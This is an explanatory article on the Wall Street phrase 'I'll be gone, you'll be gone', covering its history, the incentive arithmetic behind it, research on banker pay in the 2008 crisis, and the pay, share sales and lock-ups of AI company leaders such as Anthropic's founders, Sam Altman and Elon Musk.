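# "I'll be gone, you'll be gone" (IBGYBG) and the incentives of AI company executives

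## What does "I'll be gone, you'll be gone" mean, and where does it come from?

"I'll be gone, you'll be gone", usually shortened to IBGYBG, is Wall Street slang for the attitude of people who profit from a deal now and expect to have left before it fails. The bankers who arrange a deal collect their fees and bonuses around the time it closes. If it fails three years later, they have changed jobs or retired with the money, and someone else takes the loss. The phrase became more widely known after the 2008 financial crisis, as an explanation of why bankers had sold mortgage investments that then collapsed. Some critics now accuse AI company executives of the same attitude.

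Richard Michalek, a lawyer who worked at the bond-rating agency Moody's from 1999 to 2007, gave one first-hand account of the phrase to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Statement of Richard Michalek*, Michalek (2010) said that an investment bank working for a fee had a clear incentive to "get the deal closed", and that a problem that came up later was "just another case of 'IBGYBG'". Michalek learned the phrase from a banker who was growing impatient with how closely Michalek wanted to check a deal's documents.

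Many of the deals were collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A bank buys a pool of loans or bonds and pays for it by selling new debt in slices. The top slice has first claim on the money from the pool, and the bottom slice takes the first losses in return for a higher rate of interest. Moody's normally put two analysts on each deal. One tested the bank's financial model, and the other, a lawyer like Michalek, checked that the legal documents described the same structure as the model. Ten bullet points in a banker's summary could turn into ten or fifteen pages of legal prose, in which a small slip of punctuation or syntax could change the terms of the debt. The bankers found this level of checking "a barely tolerable annoyance". When an error surfaced after closing, someone had to amend the documents, and Moody's sometimes had to consider cutting the rating. The cost typically fell on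 the investors or on the asset manager who ran the pool, not on the bank.

The banker's "you'll be gone" suggested that Michalek, whose job was to catch mistakes, would have moved on too, so neither of them had a reason to care. Michalek wrote that the failures of the rating process were "neither surprising nor unexpected" given the incentives that competent and rational people faced.

### From telecom companies to mortgages

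The phrase is older than the mortgage boom that made it famous. Jonathan Knee, a professor at Columbia Business School who had worked at Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, used it in the opening pages of *The Accidental Investment Banker*, his 2006 memoir of the 1990s banking boom and the bust that followed. A review of the book, *IBG YBG* (2006), reproduces the passage. Knee credits the phrase to bankers at Morgan Stanley who were pushing "questionable telecom credits", meaning finance for telecom companies that might not be able to repay. When their checks on a company turned up something troubling, someone on the team would whisper "IBG YBG", meaning that they would find a way to do the business anyway.

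Knee blames job insecurity as much as greed. Bankers had once risen by serving the client, the firm and the public together. During the boom, a "culture of contingency" took over, in which any day might be a banker's last and bankers were judged by the revenue they brought in that day. Competition made this worse. The preface to the German edition, *Million Dollar Boys* (Knee, 2007), describes a market in which winning business often depended on a willingness to loosen the firm's principles. So for some of these bankers, "gone" meant that they expected to be fired, rather than to leave comfortably with the money.

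The next dated use is from August 13, 2007, when the US mortgage market was already in trouble. *IBGYBG*, a dictionary entry from the language radio programme A Way with Words, quotes a Huffington Post article by Charles Green. Green wrote that Wall Street had invented the phrase "only a few years ago", and that it meant "let's do the deal and let the suckers pay for it". By "suckers" he meant consumers taking out second mortgages without having to show an income.

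People also used shorter versions of the phrase. In December 2008 the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman described a worker earning $14,000 a year who got a mortgage for a $750,000 house, with nothing down and no payments for two years. A bank then bundled the mortgage with a hundred others into bonds. A blog post, *Thomas Friedman and "I'll Be Gone" Capitalism* (2008), took its name for the whole system from the column. In a later talk, covered in Mendoza College of Business' *'Flat Earth' Friedman says financial crisis was a 'warning heart attack'*, Friedman extended "IBG" and "YBG" to home buyers who walked away from their loans, and compared them all with people who ignore climate change.

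Even so, the phrase was new to many people when Michalek's statement came out in April 2010. A columnist in The Nation, who had first heard it that week, said it succinctly expressed "the logic of looting" and compared that logic to taking an iPad from an unlocked car on an empty street. This reading assumes the bankers knew what they were doing, but the columnist acknowledged that hubris and groupthink were the real explanation for many of them.

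Michalek submitted the statement again in June 2010, to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which a 2009 law had created to investigate the causes of the crisis. The commission's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) describes IBGYBG as a term newly coined on Wall Street, where banks were packaging home loans into securities. The passage, as reproduced in a blogger's notes, uses the term for deals that brought "big fees up front" and risked "much larger losses" later, and says IBGYBG "worked at every level".

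The commission was wrong to call the term new, since Knee's book had appeared five years earlier and connects it with telecom companies. It is not known who used it first. Knee, who worked at Morgan Stanley, says that the team there coined it, but people easily assume that slang they hear in their office was invented there. Green's "few years" is too vague to settle the question. Michalek gives no date for the conversation with the impatient banker, though the banker "quoted" the phrase, which suggests that it was already in use.

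"Every level" is the more useful part of the commission's passage because it applies the idea to a chain of sales, not just a few cynical bankers. Property investors at one end of the chain bought houses to resell them for a quick gain. *Crisis and Response*, a history by the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, places these investors among the main drivers of the boom. Further along, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, brokers, lenders and Wall Street banks all had more to gain from making many loans than from making sound ones. Patricia Lindsay, a former fraud specialist at the lender New Century, told the commission that a good loan had changed from "one that pays" to "one that could be sold".

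Some investors could also be "gone" while still holding their investment, because they had already made their money. Michalek describes buyers of the bottom slice of a CDO who preferred pools full of risky, high-interest debt. Those pools paid out so much in the first few years that the buyers could reach their target return even if defaults later wiped out their slice. Holders of the top slice needed the same pool to perform for its whole life.

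IBGYBG is a charge against individuals, and their own firms can be among the victims, as the banks often were. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission wrote that for the bankers who put CDOs together, "volume equaled fees equaled bonuses", yet some of the greatest losses fell on Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, which had arranged many of the deals. Knee had made the same point about the telecom bankers, writing that the people who would pay later were the investors "or Morgan Stanley itself".

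### The incentive as an inequality

Suppose that a deal brings in a gain F now and, with probability p, causes a loss L later. Over many such deals the losses average pL per deal, so the deal is bad overall if

F < pL.

The banker who decides on the deal gets only a share b of the gain, and bears only a share s of the loss. A banker who cares about nothing but the money still wants the deal if

bF > psL.

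If b and s are equal, the two tests agree, and the banker turns down any deal that is bad overall. If s is smaller than b, some deals that do more harm than good still pay the banker. In the IBGYBG case, s is near zero, so the right-hand side is also near zero, and nearly any deal with a fee looks worth doing to the banker, however large L is.

Take a deal with F = $10m, p = 30% and L = $50m. The average loss is $15m, so the deal loses $5m on average. What the banker expects to make depends on the terms:

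| The banker's terms | Calculation | Expected result for the banker |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the gain, none of the loss | 10% × $10m | +$1m |
| 10% of the gain, which the firm holds back and cancels if the loss comes | 70% × $1m | +$0.7m |
| 10% of the gain and 10% of the loss | $1m − (30% × $5m) | −$0.5m |

The second row is an example of deferral, in which the firm holds back part of a person's pay for some years so that it can cut that pay if losses appear. Deferral leaves the deal less attractive to the banker, but still attractive. A banker who gives up a $1m bonus when the deal loses $50m bears 2% of the loss, and in this example the banker has a reason to refuse only if s is above about 6.7%, or $3.3m. Holding back the bonus can't reach that level, because the banker can lose no more than the bonus itself.

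Deferral has more effect when the banker can choose between deals. Suppose a safe alternative earns $8m and never fails. If the bonus is paid at once, the banker prefers the risky deal, which pays him $1m rather than $0.8m. Holding the bonus back lowers his expected bonus from the risky deal to $0.7m, so he prefers the safe one.

Bankers being gone and bankers being unable to pay are therefore separate problems. Deferring a bonus lets the firm withhold it after the banker has left, but this only partly solves the second problem, because only the bonus is at stake.

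The larger a loss is, the smaller the share of it a banker can pay. This matters most for tail risks, which are small chances of very large losses. If the deal in the example instead had a 0.1% chance of losing $50bn, it would lose $40m on average. A banker who stayed at the firm and stood to lose a personal fortune of $5m would have an expected loss of only $5,000, against a $1m bonus. This is called limited liability, which means that a person can lose no more than a fixed amount, however large the harm. Company law limits shareholders' losses to what they invested, and in practice nobody else can pay more than they own.

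The bank may bear part of the rest of the loss, and so may investors who chose to buy, perhaps relying on a rating that was too generous. Any loss that falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as taxpayers who fund a rescue, is an externality. The remedies differ because a bank can rewrite its bankers' contracts and investors can demand better terms, but outsiders have no contract through which to protect themselves.

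Two other states of mind lead to the same decision as IBGYBG, even in a banker who bears 10% of the loss. One is short-termism, or giving too little weight to gains and losses that come after one's pay is settled. If the banker counts each dollar of later loss as 60 cents, the expected loss of $1.5m feels like $0.9m, and the deal seems to net $0.1m.

The other is a mistaken belief about the risk. The deal breaks even at p = 20%. A banker who sincerely puts the chance of failure at 10% expects to make $0.5m personally, believes the deal is good for everyone, and signs. Outsiders cannot tell this banker from the one who plans to be gone. Making the banker bear a larger share of the loss would not help much, since the banker does not expect a loss.

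### Pay in shares

Senior staff often receive much of their pay in shares or promises of shares, and the form of the promise changes both b and s. Vesting is the schedule on which promised shares become the employee's own, for instance a quarter each year for four years. An employee who leaves usually gives up any unvested shares. This gives employees a reason to stay, but it does not by itself make anyone pay for a loss that appears after the last shares have vested.

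A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise of a share, which the company delivers once a condition is met, such as a period of service or a stock market listing. Its value rises and falls with the share price. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. If that price is $20 and the share rises to $50, the option is worth $30 when used. If the share falls to $5, the holder doesn't buy. An RSU would still be worth $5 and could fall further, whereas the option holder has nothing more to lose and would gain from a risky bet that might bring the price back above $20.

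Both forms make an employee share in losses that reach the company, but not in harm to outsiders unless a court, a regulator or angry customers make the company bear the loss and its share price falls.

Timing also matters, because someone who has sold their shares loses nothing if the price later falls. Deferral applies to pay the firm has not yet handed over. A clawback recovers pay the person has already received, so it can in principle reach a banker who left years ago. It is harder to carry out, because the firm has to find the money and the person may have spent it.

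## Did bankers take the risks because they expected to be gone?

IBGYBG explains the 2008 crisis only if bankers could keep the money from deals that later failed, and knew, or at least suspected, that the deals would fail. The evidence is strong for the first condition but much weaker for the second. That weakness matters because governments that regulated bankers' pay after the crisis assumed that this pay had led to excessive risk-taking, as Bhagat and Bolton (2011) pointed out.

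### What the executives kept

When the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, their leaders seemed to have lost fortunes too. James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns until January 2008, got $61m for shares that had been worth $963m at their peak a year earlier. Richard Fuld of Lehman had a paper loss of $931m. Several commentators concluded that pay could not be to blame, since nobody would knowingly gamble with that much of their own money.

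Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, replied that these figures left out what the executives had already taken home. Using company filings, they followed the top five executives at each bank from 2000 to 2008. They added up cash bonuses, share sales and whatever the executives' remaining holdings were worth after the crash, and compared the total with the value of their holdings at the start. Subtracting one from the other gives the last row below, in millions of 2009 dollars:

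| | Cayne | Bear Stearns top five | Fuld | Lehman top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 88 | 327 | 62 | 164 |
| Share sales, net | 289 | 1,106 | 461 | 850 |
| Left after the crash | 12 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 388 | 1,462 | 523 | 1,014 |
| Holdings at the start | 360 | 798 | 301 | 601 |
| Gain over the period | 28 | 664 | 222 | 413 |

Both executive teams made a lot of money overall, while shareholders who held on from 2000 lost most of theirs. The banks based the 2006 bonuses on "record" earnings, and when those earnings turned into losses, neither bank took any of the bonuses back. Cayne gained little over the nine years because he had kept most of his shares. All the executives would have made much more if their banks had survived.

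Nearly all of these executives were still in their jobs when their banks collapsed. They were "gone" only in the sense that they had already cashed out much of their stake by selling shares every year. Both banks generally made executives wait five years before selling shares they received as pay, but long-serving executives had older awards that became available to sell each year. Between 2000 and 2007, the Lehman team sold 23.5 million shares, and it still held 18.8 million in 2008. The Bear Stearns team sold 8.1 million and still held 6.8 million. (Both counts leave out one executive who had left.) People who sell shares every year have a reason to want a high share price every year, even if achieving it makes a later collapse more likely.

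Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not see the collapse coming, since they could have sold more shares in 2007 and didn't. They also accept that an executive who saw no danger would have made the same decisions under any pay scheme. The study covers only two banks, both of which failed, so it can't show whether executives at safer banks had cashed out any less.

### Did banks do better when the boss had more to lose?

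A larger sample points the other way. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) covers 98 US banks and other financial firms, 95 of which had complete data on the chief executive's pay and holdings. It measures how much each chief executive would gain if the firm's share price rose by 1%. The median gain at the end of 2006 was about $0.5m. The paper then examines how the firms' shares performed from July 2007 to December 2008.

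Banks whose bosses had more at stake did worse, the opposite of what we would expect if the trouble came from bosses with too little at stake. When a chief executive's stake was one standard deviation higher on the dollar measure, the bank's share return was 9.6 percentage points lower, after allowing for the bank's size, earlier performance and other factors. Return on equity, or profit relative to the shareholders' capital, was 10.5 points lower. Banks that gave more stock options did no worse than others. Banks that paid large cash bonuses relative to salary did worse, but this link disappeared once other differences between the banks were accounted for.

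This finding depends on measuring the stake in dollars. When Fahlenbrach and Stulz used the percentage of the bank that the chief executive owned, the link with share returns was too weak to distinguish from chance. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that large stakes did not protect the banks, but weaker evidence that they made things worse.

More than three-quarters of the chief executives also reported no share sales in 2007 and 2008. A search found no hedging contracts, which would have protected them from a falling price while they kept the shares. The average chief executive lost $31.5m on shares and the median about $5.1m. This is hard to explain if they knew what was coming.

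The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measure executives' gains and losses from the end of 2006, while Bebchuk and colleagues measure them from 2000. A chief executive could have made a lot of money from routine share sales over those six years and still have been surprised by the crisis that followed.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz measure how closely a chief executive's fortune follows the shareholders', but shareholders have limited liability. In a bank that runs mostly on borrowed money, they collect the gains from a risky strategy, while lenders, the deposit insurer and taxpayers may bear much of the loss. Fahlenbrach and Stulz discuss earlier research that makes this point about deposit insurance. A chief executive who served shareholders perfectly could therefore still have imposed large losses on everyone else. The study is evidence against the idea that bosses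 cheated their shareholders, but it doesn't settle whether bosses and shareholders together passed costs to the public.

### The people who made the deals

Neither study covers the people the phrase was first used about. Michalek's impatient banker and Knee's telecom team arranged deals rather than running the bank, and a fee this year probably mattered more to them than a fortune in old shares. US companies have to publish the pay of only a handful of top executives, so nobody has comparable figures for the people who put the CDOs together. Even among the top five, those below the chief executive had a median of $6m at stake in shares and options, compared with $35.6m for chief executives. The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different people, since one quotes a deal-maker's joke and the other cites chief executives' losses.

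The deals' effects are better documented than the deal-makers' pay. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) cites many studies that found lenders checked risky borrowers less carefully when they planned to sell the loans. The inequality predicts this when s, the decision-maker's share of the loss, is close to zero. But lenders might also check less carefully because they feel certain that house prices will rise, since even a risky borrower could then sell the house and repay the loan.

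Cheng and colleagues looked at what people in the business did with their own homes to find out what they believed. A cynic and an optimist will both sell a mortgage bond, since someone else takes the risk. But anyone who buys a house bears any fall in its price, so a cynic should sell their home, or at least not buy one, while an optimist should buy.

The study sampled 400 people from the attendance list of the January 2006 main conference of the securitisation industry, which turns loans into bonds that investors can buy. Most were vice presidents, managing directors and the like. The study compared them with 400 analysts who covered companies outside housebuilding and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. The analysts were a good comparison because they worked for similar firms and their incomes also rose in the boom. Public records showed every home these people had bought or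 sold.

The securitisation managers stayed in the housing market near its peak. In 2005, they sold homes without replacing them at a rate of 2.4 per 100 homeowners, against 4.4 for the analysts and 6.0 for the lawyers. They bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones at a rate of 12.1 per 100, against 7.0 and 8.2. After adjusting for age and for who already owned several homes, the gap in purchases between the managers and the analysts was 6.8 per 100, which was statistically significant. The gap with the lawyers was smaller and not statistically significant. The managers were especially likely to buy in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger than in New York.

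Their housing portfolios also returned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts' did over 2000–2010, and 2.7 points of this gap came from when and where they traded. Within the group, those who issued mortgage securities did worse on their housing trades than those who bought them, by about 6 points, even though the issuers should have been the most likely to know if the securities were bad.

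Cheng and colleagues checked several other explanations. It seems unlikely that these people knew about the bubble but bought anyway because they had so much bonus money. Their average income at the time of purchase did rise, from $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006. But someone who expected the bonuses to stop would have bought a cheaper house relative to income, and the average ratio of price to income rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4. These buyers also sold many of the homes once the crash began, which suggests they had expected the good years to last. There is also little sign that they planned to leave any loss with the mortgage lender. People with that plan should have borrowed more heavily or favoured states where a lender cannot pursue a borrower for the shortfall, and these buyers did neither.

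This is the best evidence against the most cynical reading of IBGYBG, but it tests only whether people in securitisation knew that a broad housing crash was likely and close. A banker could believe that house prices were safe overall and still know that a particular pool of loans was full of lies. These managers were not subprime borrowers, so what they did with their own houses is weak evidence of what they thought of subprime loans. The study also had no data on their other investments, so some may have bet against housing elsewhere, although that was difficult and expensive.

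The study also can't explain why the managers were wrong. Someone whose bonus depends on house prices going up has a reason to believe they will, and little reason to look for bad news. Cheng and colleagues accept that poor incentives may have distorted beliefs in this way. A banker like that believes the deal is sound when he says so, but he might have checked it more carefully if he had stood to lose more.

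### Which came first, the pay or the risk?

The financial firms that paid best before the crisis were often the ones that got into serious trouble. In *Yesterday's Heroes*, Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015) studied the pay of the top five executives at each of 349 US financial firms from 1992 to 2008. Bear Stearns, Lehman, the mortgage lender Countrywide and the insurer AIG all paid unusually well for their size and type of business. This pattern alone doesn't show that high pay made their managers reckless.

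The authors argue that cause and effect may run the other way. A firm gives its managers shares so that they will work hard, but most people dislike having their wealth swing up and down. The riskier the firm, the more it has to pay someone to accept the same stake. In the standard model the extra pay is

½ γ b² σ²,

where b is the manager's share of the firm's results, σ² is the variance of those results and γ is how much the manager dislikes risk. If the results swing twice as widely, σ doubles and the extra pay is four times as large. Nobody in this story takes a risk because of a bonus. The firm was risky to begin with, and it pays people for putting up with that.

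To test this, the authors needed a measure of risk that current pay could not have caused. They used the riskiness of the firm's shares in the previous year and, for 260 firms, in its first year on the stock market, which was often much earlier. Beta measures how strongly a firm's shares move with the market, and a beta one standard deviation higher predicted pay 0.27 standard deviations higher the following year. With beta from the firm's first year on the market, the figure was 0.23. Managers at riskier firms did not own noticeably smaller stakes in them, so their wealth was more exposed to risk.

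This weakens the simple argument that high pay caused recklessness, but doesn't refute it. A firm that started out risky may also have started out with a culture of big bonuses, and both may have lasted. The pay needed to attract someone to a risky job can also still encourage that person to take more risk once hired. And comparing firms by the average pay of their top five executives cannot show how a bonus affected a particular trader's decisions in 2005.

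*Yesterday's Heroes* also found no sign that pay and risk were higher where managers were better protected from shareholders, as they should have been if managers were enriching themselves behind shareholders' backs. Big institutional investors, who are best placed to object, owned more of the risky, high-paying firms. It looks as though many shareholders wanted the risk, in which case giving them more say over pay would do little to reduce it.

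### Deferral and clawback since the crisis

Regulators acted without waiting for economists to agree, and there was a reasonable case for doing so. Bebchuk and colleagues argued that even if honest mistakes had caused this crisis, pay that rewards short-term results could cause the next one. They recommended clawbacks and deferred bonuses.

Since 2011, the European Union has required banks to defer at least 40% of the bonuses of staff who take significant risks, and 60% of the largest bonuses. The minimum deferral period was originally three years. A 2019 revision raised it to four years, and to five for the top management of significant banks.

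Britain adopted stricter rules and later relaxed them in part. From 2015 its banks had to be able to claw back bonuses for seven years after awarding them, and from 2016 the most senior managers had to wait up to seven years for the last of their deferred pay. In October 2025 regulators cut that wait to four years, closer to the rules elsewhere.

The United States has done the least. In 2010, Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main reform law passed after the crisis, required six agencies to write a joint rule against bank pay that encourages inappropriate risks. They proposed one in 2011 and a stricter one in 2016, which would have made the largest institutions defer 60% of senior executives' bonuses for four years. Some of the agencies tried again in 2024, but as of 2026 there is no final rule.

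Another part of the same Act is in force. Since December 2023, companies listed on US stock exchanges have needed a policy for recovering executives' bonuses when the company corrects its accounts and the right figures would have produced a smaller bonus. The policy must reach back three years and apply even if the executive did nothing wrong. But if a bank reports its profits accurately and then loses everything on mortgages, the rule doesn't require it to recover any bonuses.

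Bear Stearns and Lehman already made their executives wait about five years for most of their shares, which is longer than Britain now requires of its senior bankers. The European and British rules add the power to cancel deferred pay, or take it back later, when losses or misconduct come to light.

The little research on whether this changes behaviour is fairly encouraging. In *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (2021), Anya Kleymenova and İrem Tuna compared British banks with firms that Britain's new pay code did not cover. After the code came in, the banks took less risk and added less to the risk of the financial system, but more of their chief executives chose to leave. Regulators were tightening many other bank rules in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from pay.

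*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), a theoretical paper by Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp, finds that in its model a moderate mandatory delay in pay can make managers more careful under some conditions, but a very long one makes them less careful. Managers put a low value on money they will get years from now, so a long delay can make it expensive for the bank to reward careful work. Because the bank still writes the rest of the contract, it may respond by rewarding careful work less.

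## How are the leaders of AI companies paid, and when can they sell?

European and British rules make banks hold back part of their senior staff's bonuses, but no such rule covers AI companies. How soon an AI executive can sell shares depends on the company's vesting schedule and on whether there is anyone to sell to. Shares in a private company have no public market, so the company usually has to arrange a tender offer, an organised sale in which shareholders can sell some of their shares to investors. Once a company lists on a stock exchange, anyone can buy its shares, but insiders normally can't sell theirs until a set period after the listing, called a lock-up, has ended.

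A lock-up protects the share price from a flood of sales. Like deferral, it makes insiders wait, but it doesn't let the company cancel their shares if something goes wrong in the meantime, so they lose money only if the share price falls.

### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Its seven co-founders own almost equal stakes. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives figures from the registration statement, the document a US company files before it lists. At the end of September, the smallest stake was 231.8 million shares and the largest was 244.2 million. Each was about 1.4% of the company, counting shares that Anthropic had promised but not yet issued. Each founder already held nearly all of their stake as shares, directly or through trusts. The rest was 2,185,400 stock options and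 639,500 RSUs due to vest within 60 days.

Anthropic has to publish the pay of only two of its seven cofounders, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the Amodeis each received a salary of $654,167 in 2025, plus stock and options that Anthropic valued at about $13m in the filing. Gerut calculates that the same stock and options would be worth about $330m if the whole company were worth $2 trillion. Reports of the Amodeis' 2025 pay can therefore differ enormously even when they describe the same salary, stock and options. The lower figure is the better measure of pay because the higher one depends on a valuation that Anthropic did not reach when it listed.

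The Amodeis' salaries rose to $1.4m each in July 2026. Over the year Anthropic also granted each of them about 1.4 million options and 2.9 million RSUs. The RSUs vest quarterly over several years, starting after the listing, and only while the Amodeis still work there. The 2026 grants add up to less than 2% of what each of them already holds, so relative to their wealth, the Amodeis have far less to lose by leaving than a new employee who has only unvested RSUs.

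#### What the founders sold, and when they can sell more

All seven founders sold some shares in the listing itself. Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 the evening before trading began, and existing holders sold 23,648,646 shares. The founders account for all of these, since each sold 3,378,378 shares, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Each founder received about $280m for roughly 1.4% of their stake. Strong demand helped them. At the middle of the price range advertised earlier in November, each would have received about $250m.

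The first public trade was at $111.50 a share, and by November 24 the price had fallen to $81.91. The founders were not reacting to this fall when they sold, because the registration statement had named all seven as sellers on October 26 and their price was fixed before the first public trade. *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026), published on November 25, acknowledges that nobody can tell what their motives were. Their sale was still unusual, since existing holders sold nothing in the year's other big technology listings, SpaceX and the chipmaker Cerebras, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*.

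The founders can next sell about 180 days after the listing, in May 2027, once Anthropic has published its first-quarter results. Each can then sell 29% of their holding. At the November 24 price, that would be about $5.6bn per founder, or 20 times what each made in the listing.

Until then they are heavily exposed to the share price. According to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), each founder still holds 237 million to 241 million shares, which were worth at least $19bn on November 24. If the price halved before May, each founder would lose nearly $10bn on paper, about 35 times the cash they have taken out.

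#### Employees can sell sooner

Other insiders could sell some of their shares before May. On the first day of trading, Anthropic's staff, former staff, consultants and non-founder directors could sell 10% of the shares covered by their lock-up. That came to as many as 315 million shares, worth about $26bn at the listing price. Employees can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026.

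*Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires* (Compton, 2026) cites reports that Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held shares worth a combined $232bn. The average is about $44m each, a large sum for people well below the top of the company, though early employees probably have far more and recent ones far less.

Nobody outside the company can tell how much of this the employees have sold, because only Anthropic's eight officers and directors must report their trades. By November 26, none of the eight had reported a sale on the open market. The public record for the banks before 2008 was also limited to a few people at the top.

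The lock-up then ends in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists releases of 303 million shares on December 15 and again on January 5, then 353 million on January 19 and again on February 2. About 1.7 billion more are released after the annual results, and releases continue over the next year until every holder is free to sell. These figures include outside investors' shares as well as employees'.

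#### Control without shares

Unlike shareholders in most companies, Anthropic's founders can sell their shares and keep their votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, called Class F, held by a company that the seven founders own together. It carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, but no right to any profit. Each founder has one vote in deciding how to use it. The founders together own only about 10% of Anthropic, and they would keep control even if they sold or gave away all of that.

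The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the company's board. Its purpose is to keep Anthropic to its stated mission of developing AI responsibly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the founders are still largely in charge, because they can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. On this reading, the trust would take over once enough founders had left.

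So the usual link between control and exposure to losses is weak at Anthropic. A founder who sold all their shares in 2028 but stayed at the company would keep a vote on its direction and lose nothing if the share price later collapsed, while one who left could still lose money on any shares they kept.

#### Pledges and clawbacks

Each founder has pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic shares to philanthropy, but the pledges are not legally binding. At the November 24 price, a founder who kept the pledge would have about $4bn left, and charities would bear four-fifths of any later fall in the value of the stake. Dario Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares, more than he sold in the listing, into donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold money for charity. He no longer owns those shares but still votes them.

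It would be hard to take back any of the founders' wealth after a harm. The US clawback rule, which requires companies to recover some executive pay when they correct their accounts, now applies to Anthropic, but only to pay that depends on financial results or the share price. It doesn't cover RSUs that vest with time or shares that the founders have owned for years.

### OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is the only one of these leaders who owns no shares in his company. He told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he was paid enough for health insurance, had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. OpenAI reported paying him about $76,000 that year.

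Altman later gave a more practical reason for taking no equity. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and most of the nonprofit's directors had to have no financial interest in the business. Altman counted as one of those directors. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it gave ordinary shares to its investors and employees, but Altman still received no stake.

In the earlier inequality, b and s are both close to zero for Altman. The value of OpenAI's shares gives him no direct reason to take or refuse a risky decision. But he has money in other companies, some of which deal with OpenAI. Reddit, for example, agreed in 2024 to supply OpenAI with data when Altman was one of Reddit's largest shareholders.

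Other OpenAI leaders own large stakes in the company. Some of the details came out in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in 2026 that his stake was worth close to $30bn, more than any of Anthropic's founders held in November. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who left in 2024, said in a deposition that he still had a financial interest in the company, so he would lose money if OpenAI failed even though he is gone.

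OpenAI decided not to list in 2026, so its staff still depend on tender offers to sell their shares. In the largest one of 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6bn of shares at a price that valued the company at $500bn. Anthropic also arranged sales for its employees before it listed. A tender offer lets people cash out years before the public can judge what the company is worth, and the buyers take on the risk that the shares will lose value.

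### SpaceX

SpaceX became an AI developer in February 2026, when it took over xAI, Musk's AI company. In the months before it listed in June, Gerut reports, SpaceX gave Musk two awards totalling 1.3 billion restricted shares, which he forfeits unless certain conditions are met. Both awards require SpaceX to reach a series of market values. One also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other data centres in space. If Musk met every goal, the shares could be worth $650bn to $700bn.

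Musk's Mars award is close to the opposite of a banker's annual bonus. He can't collect it by having a good year and selling when the share price peaks, because it requires a Mars colony as well as a high share price. The award gives him a reason to keep SpaceX in business for decades and to care about what it will be able to do by then.

But a long horizon does not make someone cautious. The award pays a huge sum if SpaceX succeeds and nothing if it fails, whether it falls slightly short or goes bankrupt. In this respect it works like a stock option.

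Suppose an award will pay $600bn if the company reaches its goal. A cautious plan has a 1% chance of reaching it and no chance of ruining the company. A bold plan has a 5% chance of success and a 20% chance of ruin. The award is worth $6bn on average under the cautious plan and $30bn under the bold one, so someone who owned nothing else would choose the bold plan.

Musk also has a very large holding of ordinary SpaceX shares. If that holding is worth $500bn, a 20% chance of ruin costs him $100bn on average, far more than the $24bn that the bold plan adds to the award, so he would choose the cautious plan. If the chance of ruin were 2%, the expected loss would be $10bn and the bold plan would again be worth more to him. The ordinary shares therefore discourage him from taking large risks with the company, but not small ones. Neither calculation includes harm to people outside SpaceX.

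The US clawback rule applies more broadly at SpaceX than at Anthropic. Musk's awards depend on market value, so SpaceX would probably have to recover any shares he had earned because of false accounts.

### Microsoft and other listed companies

Microsoft is an older listed company whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not found it. He received $96.5m for the year to June 2025, mostly in shares. Much of that depends on Microsoft's performance over three years, so a bad year could always shrink some of the pay he has yet to receive.

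Microsoft also cut Nadella's bonus after hackers working for foreign governments broke into its systems in 2023 and 2024. Nadella had asked the board to reduce it to reflect his responsibility, and the board gave him $5.2m in cash instead of about $10.7m. His total pay that year still rose to $79m, and the reduction was about 7% of that. Microsoft did not have to claw anything back, because it had not yet paid the bonus.

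Executives of listed companies can sell shares regularly, as the heads of Bear Stearns and Lehman did. Bloomberg counted more than $16bn of share sales by US technology executives in 2025, including $5.7bn by Jeff Bezos of Amazon and about $1bn by Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The sellers' remaining exposure depends on how much they kept, which these totals leave out. Bezos sold only about 3% of his Amazon shares.

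The table below compares the main holders as of early December 2026.

| Holder | Size of stake | Earliest sale | Exposure to later losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each Anthropic founder | About 1.4% of the company, worth roughly $19bn | Sold $280m in the listing; can sell 29% of the rest from about May 2027 | Nearly the whole stake until May 2027, then whatever they keep |
| Anthropic employees | About $232bn between 5,300 people | 10% on the first day of trading; 35% more after the 2026 results | Whatever they keep, which they need not disclose |
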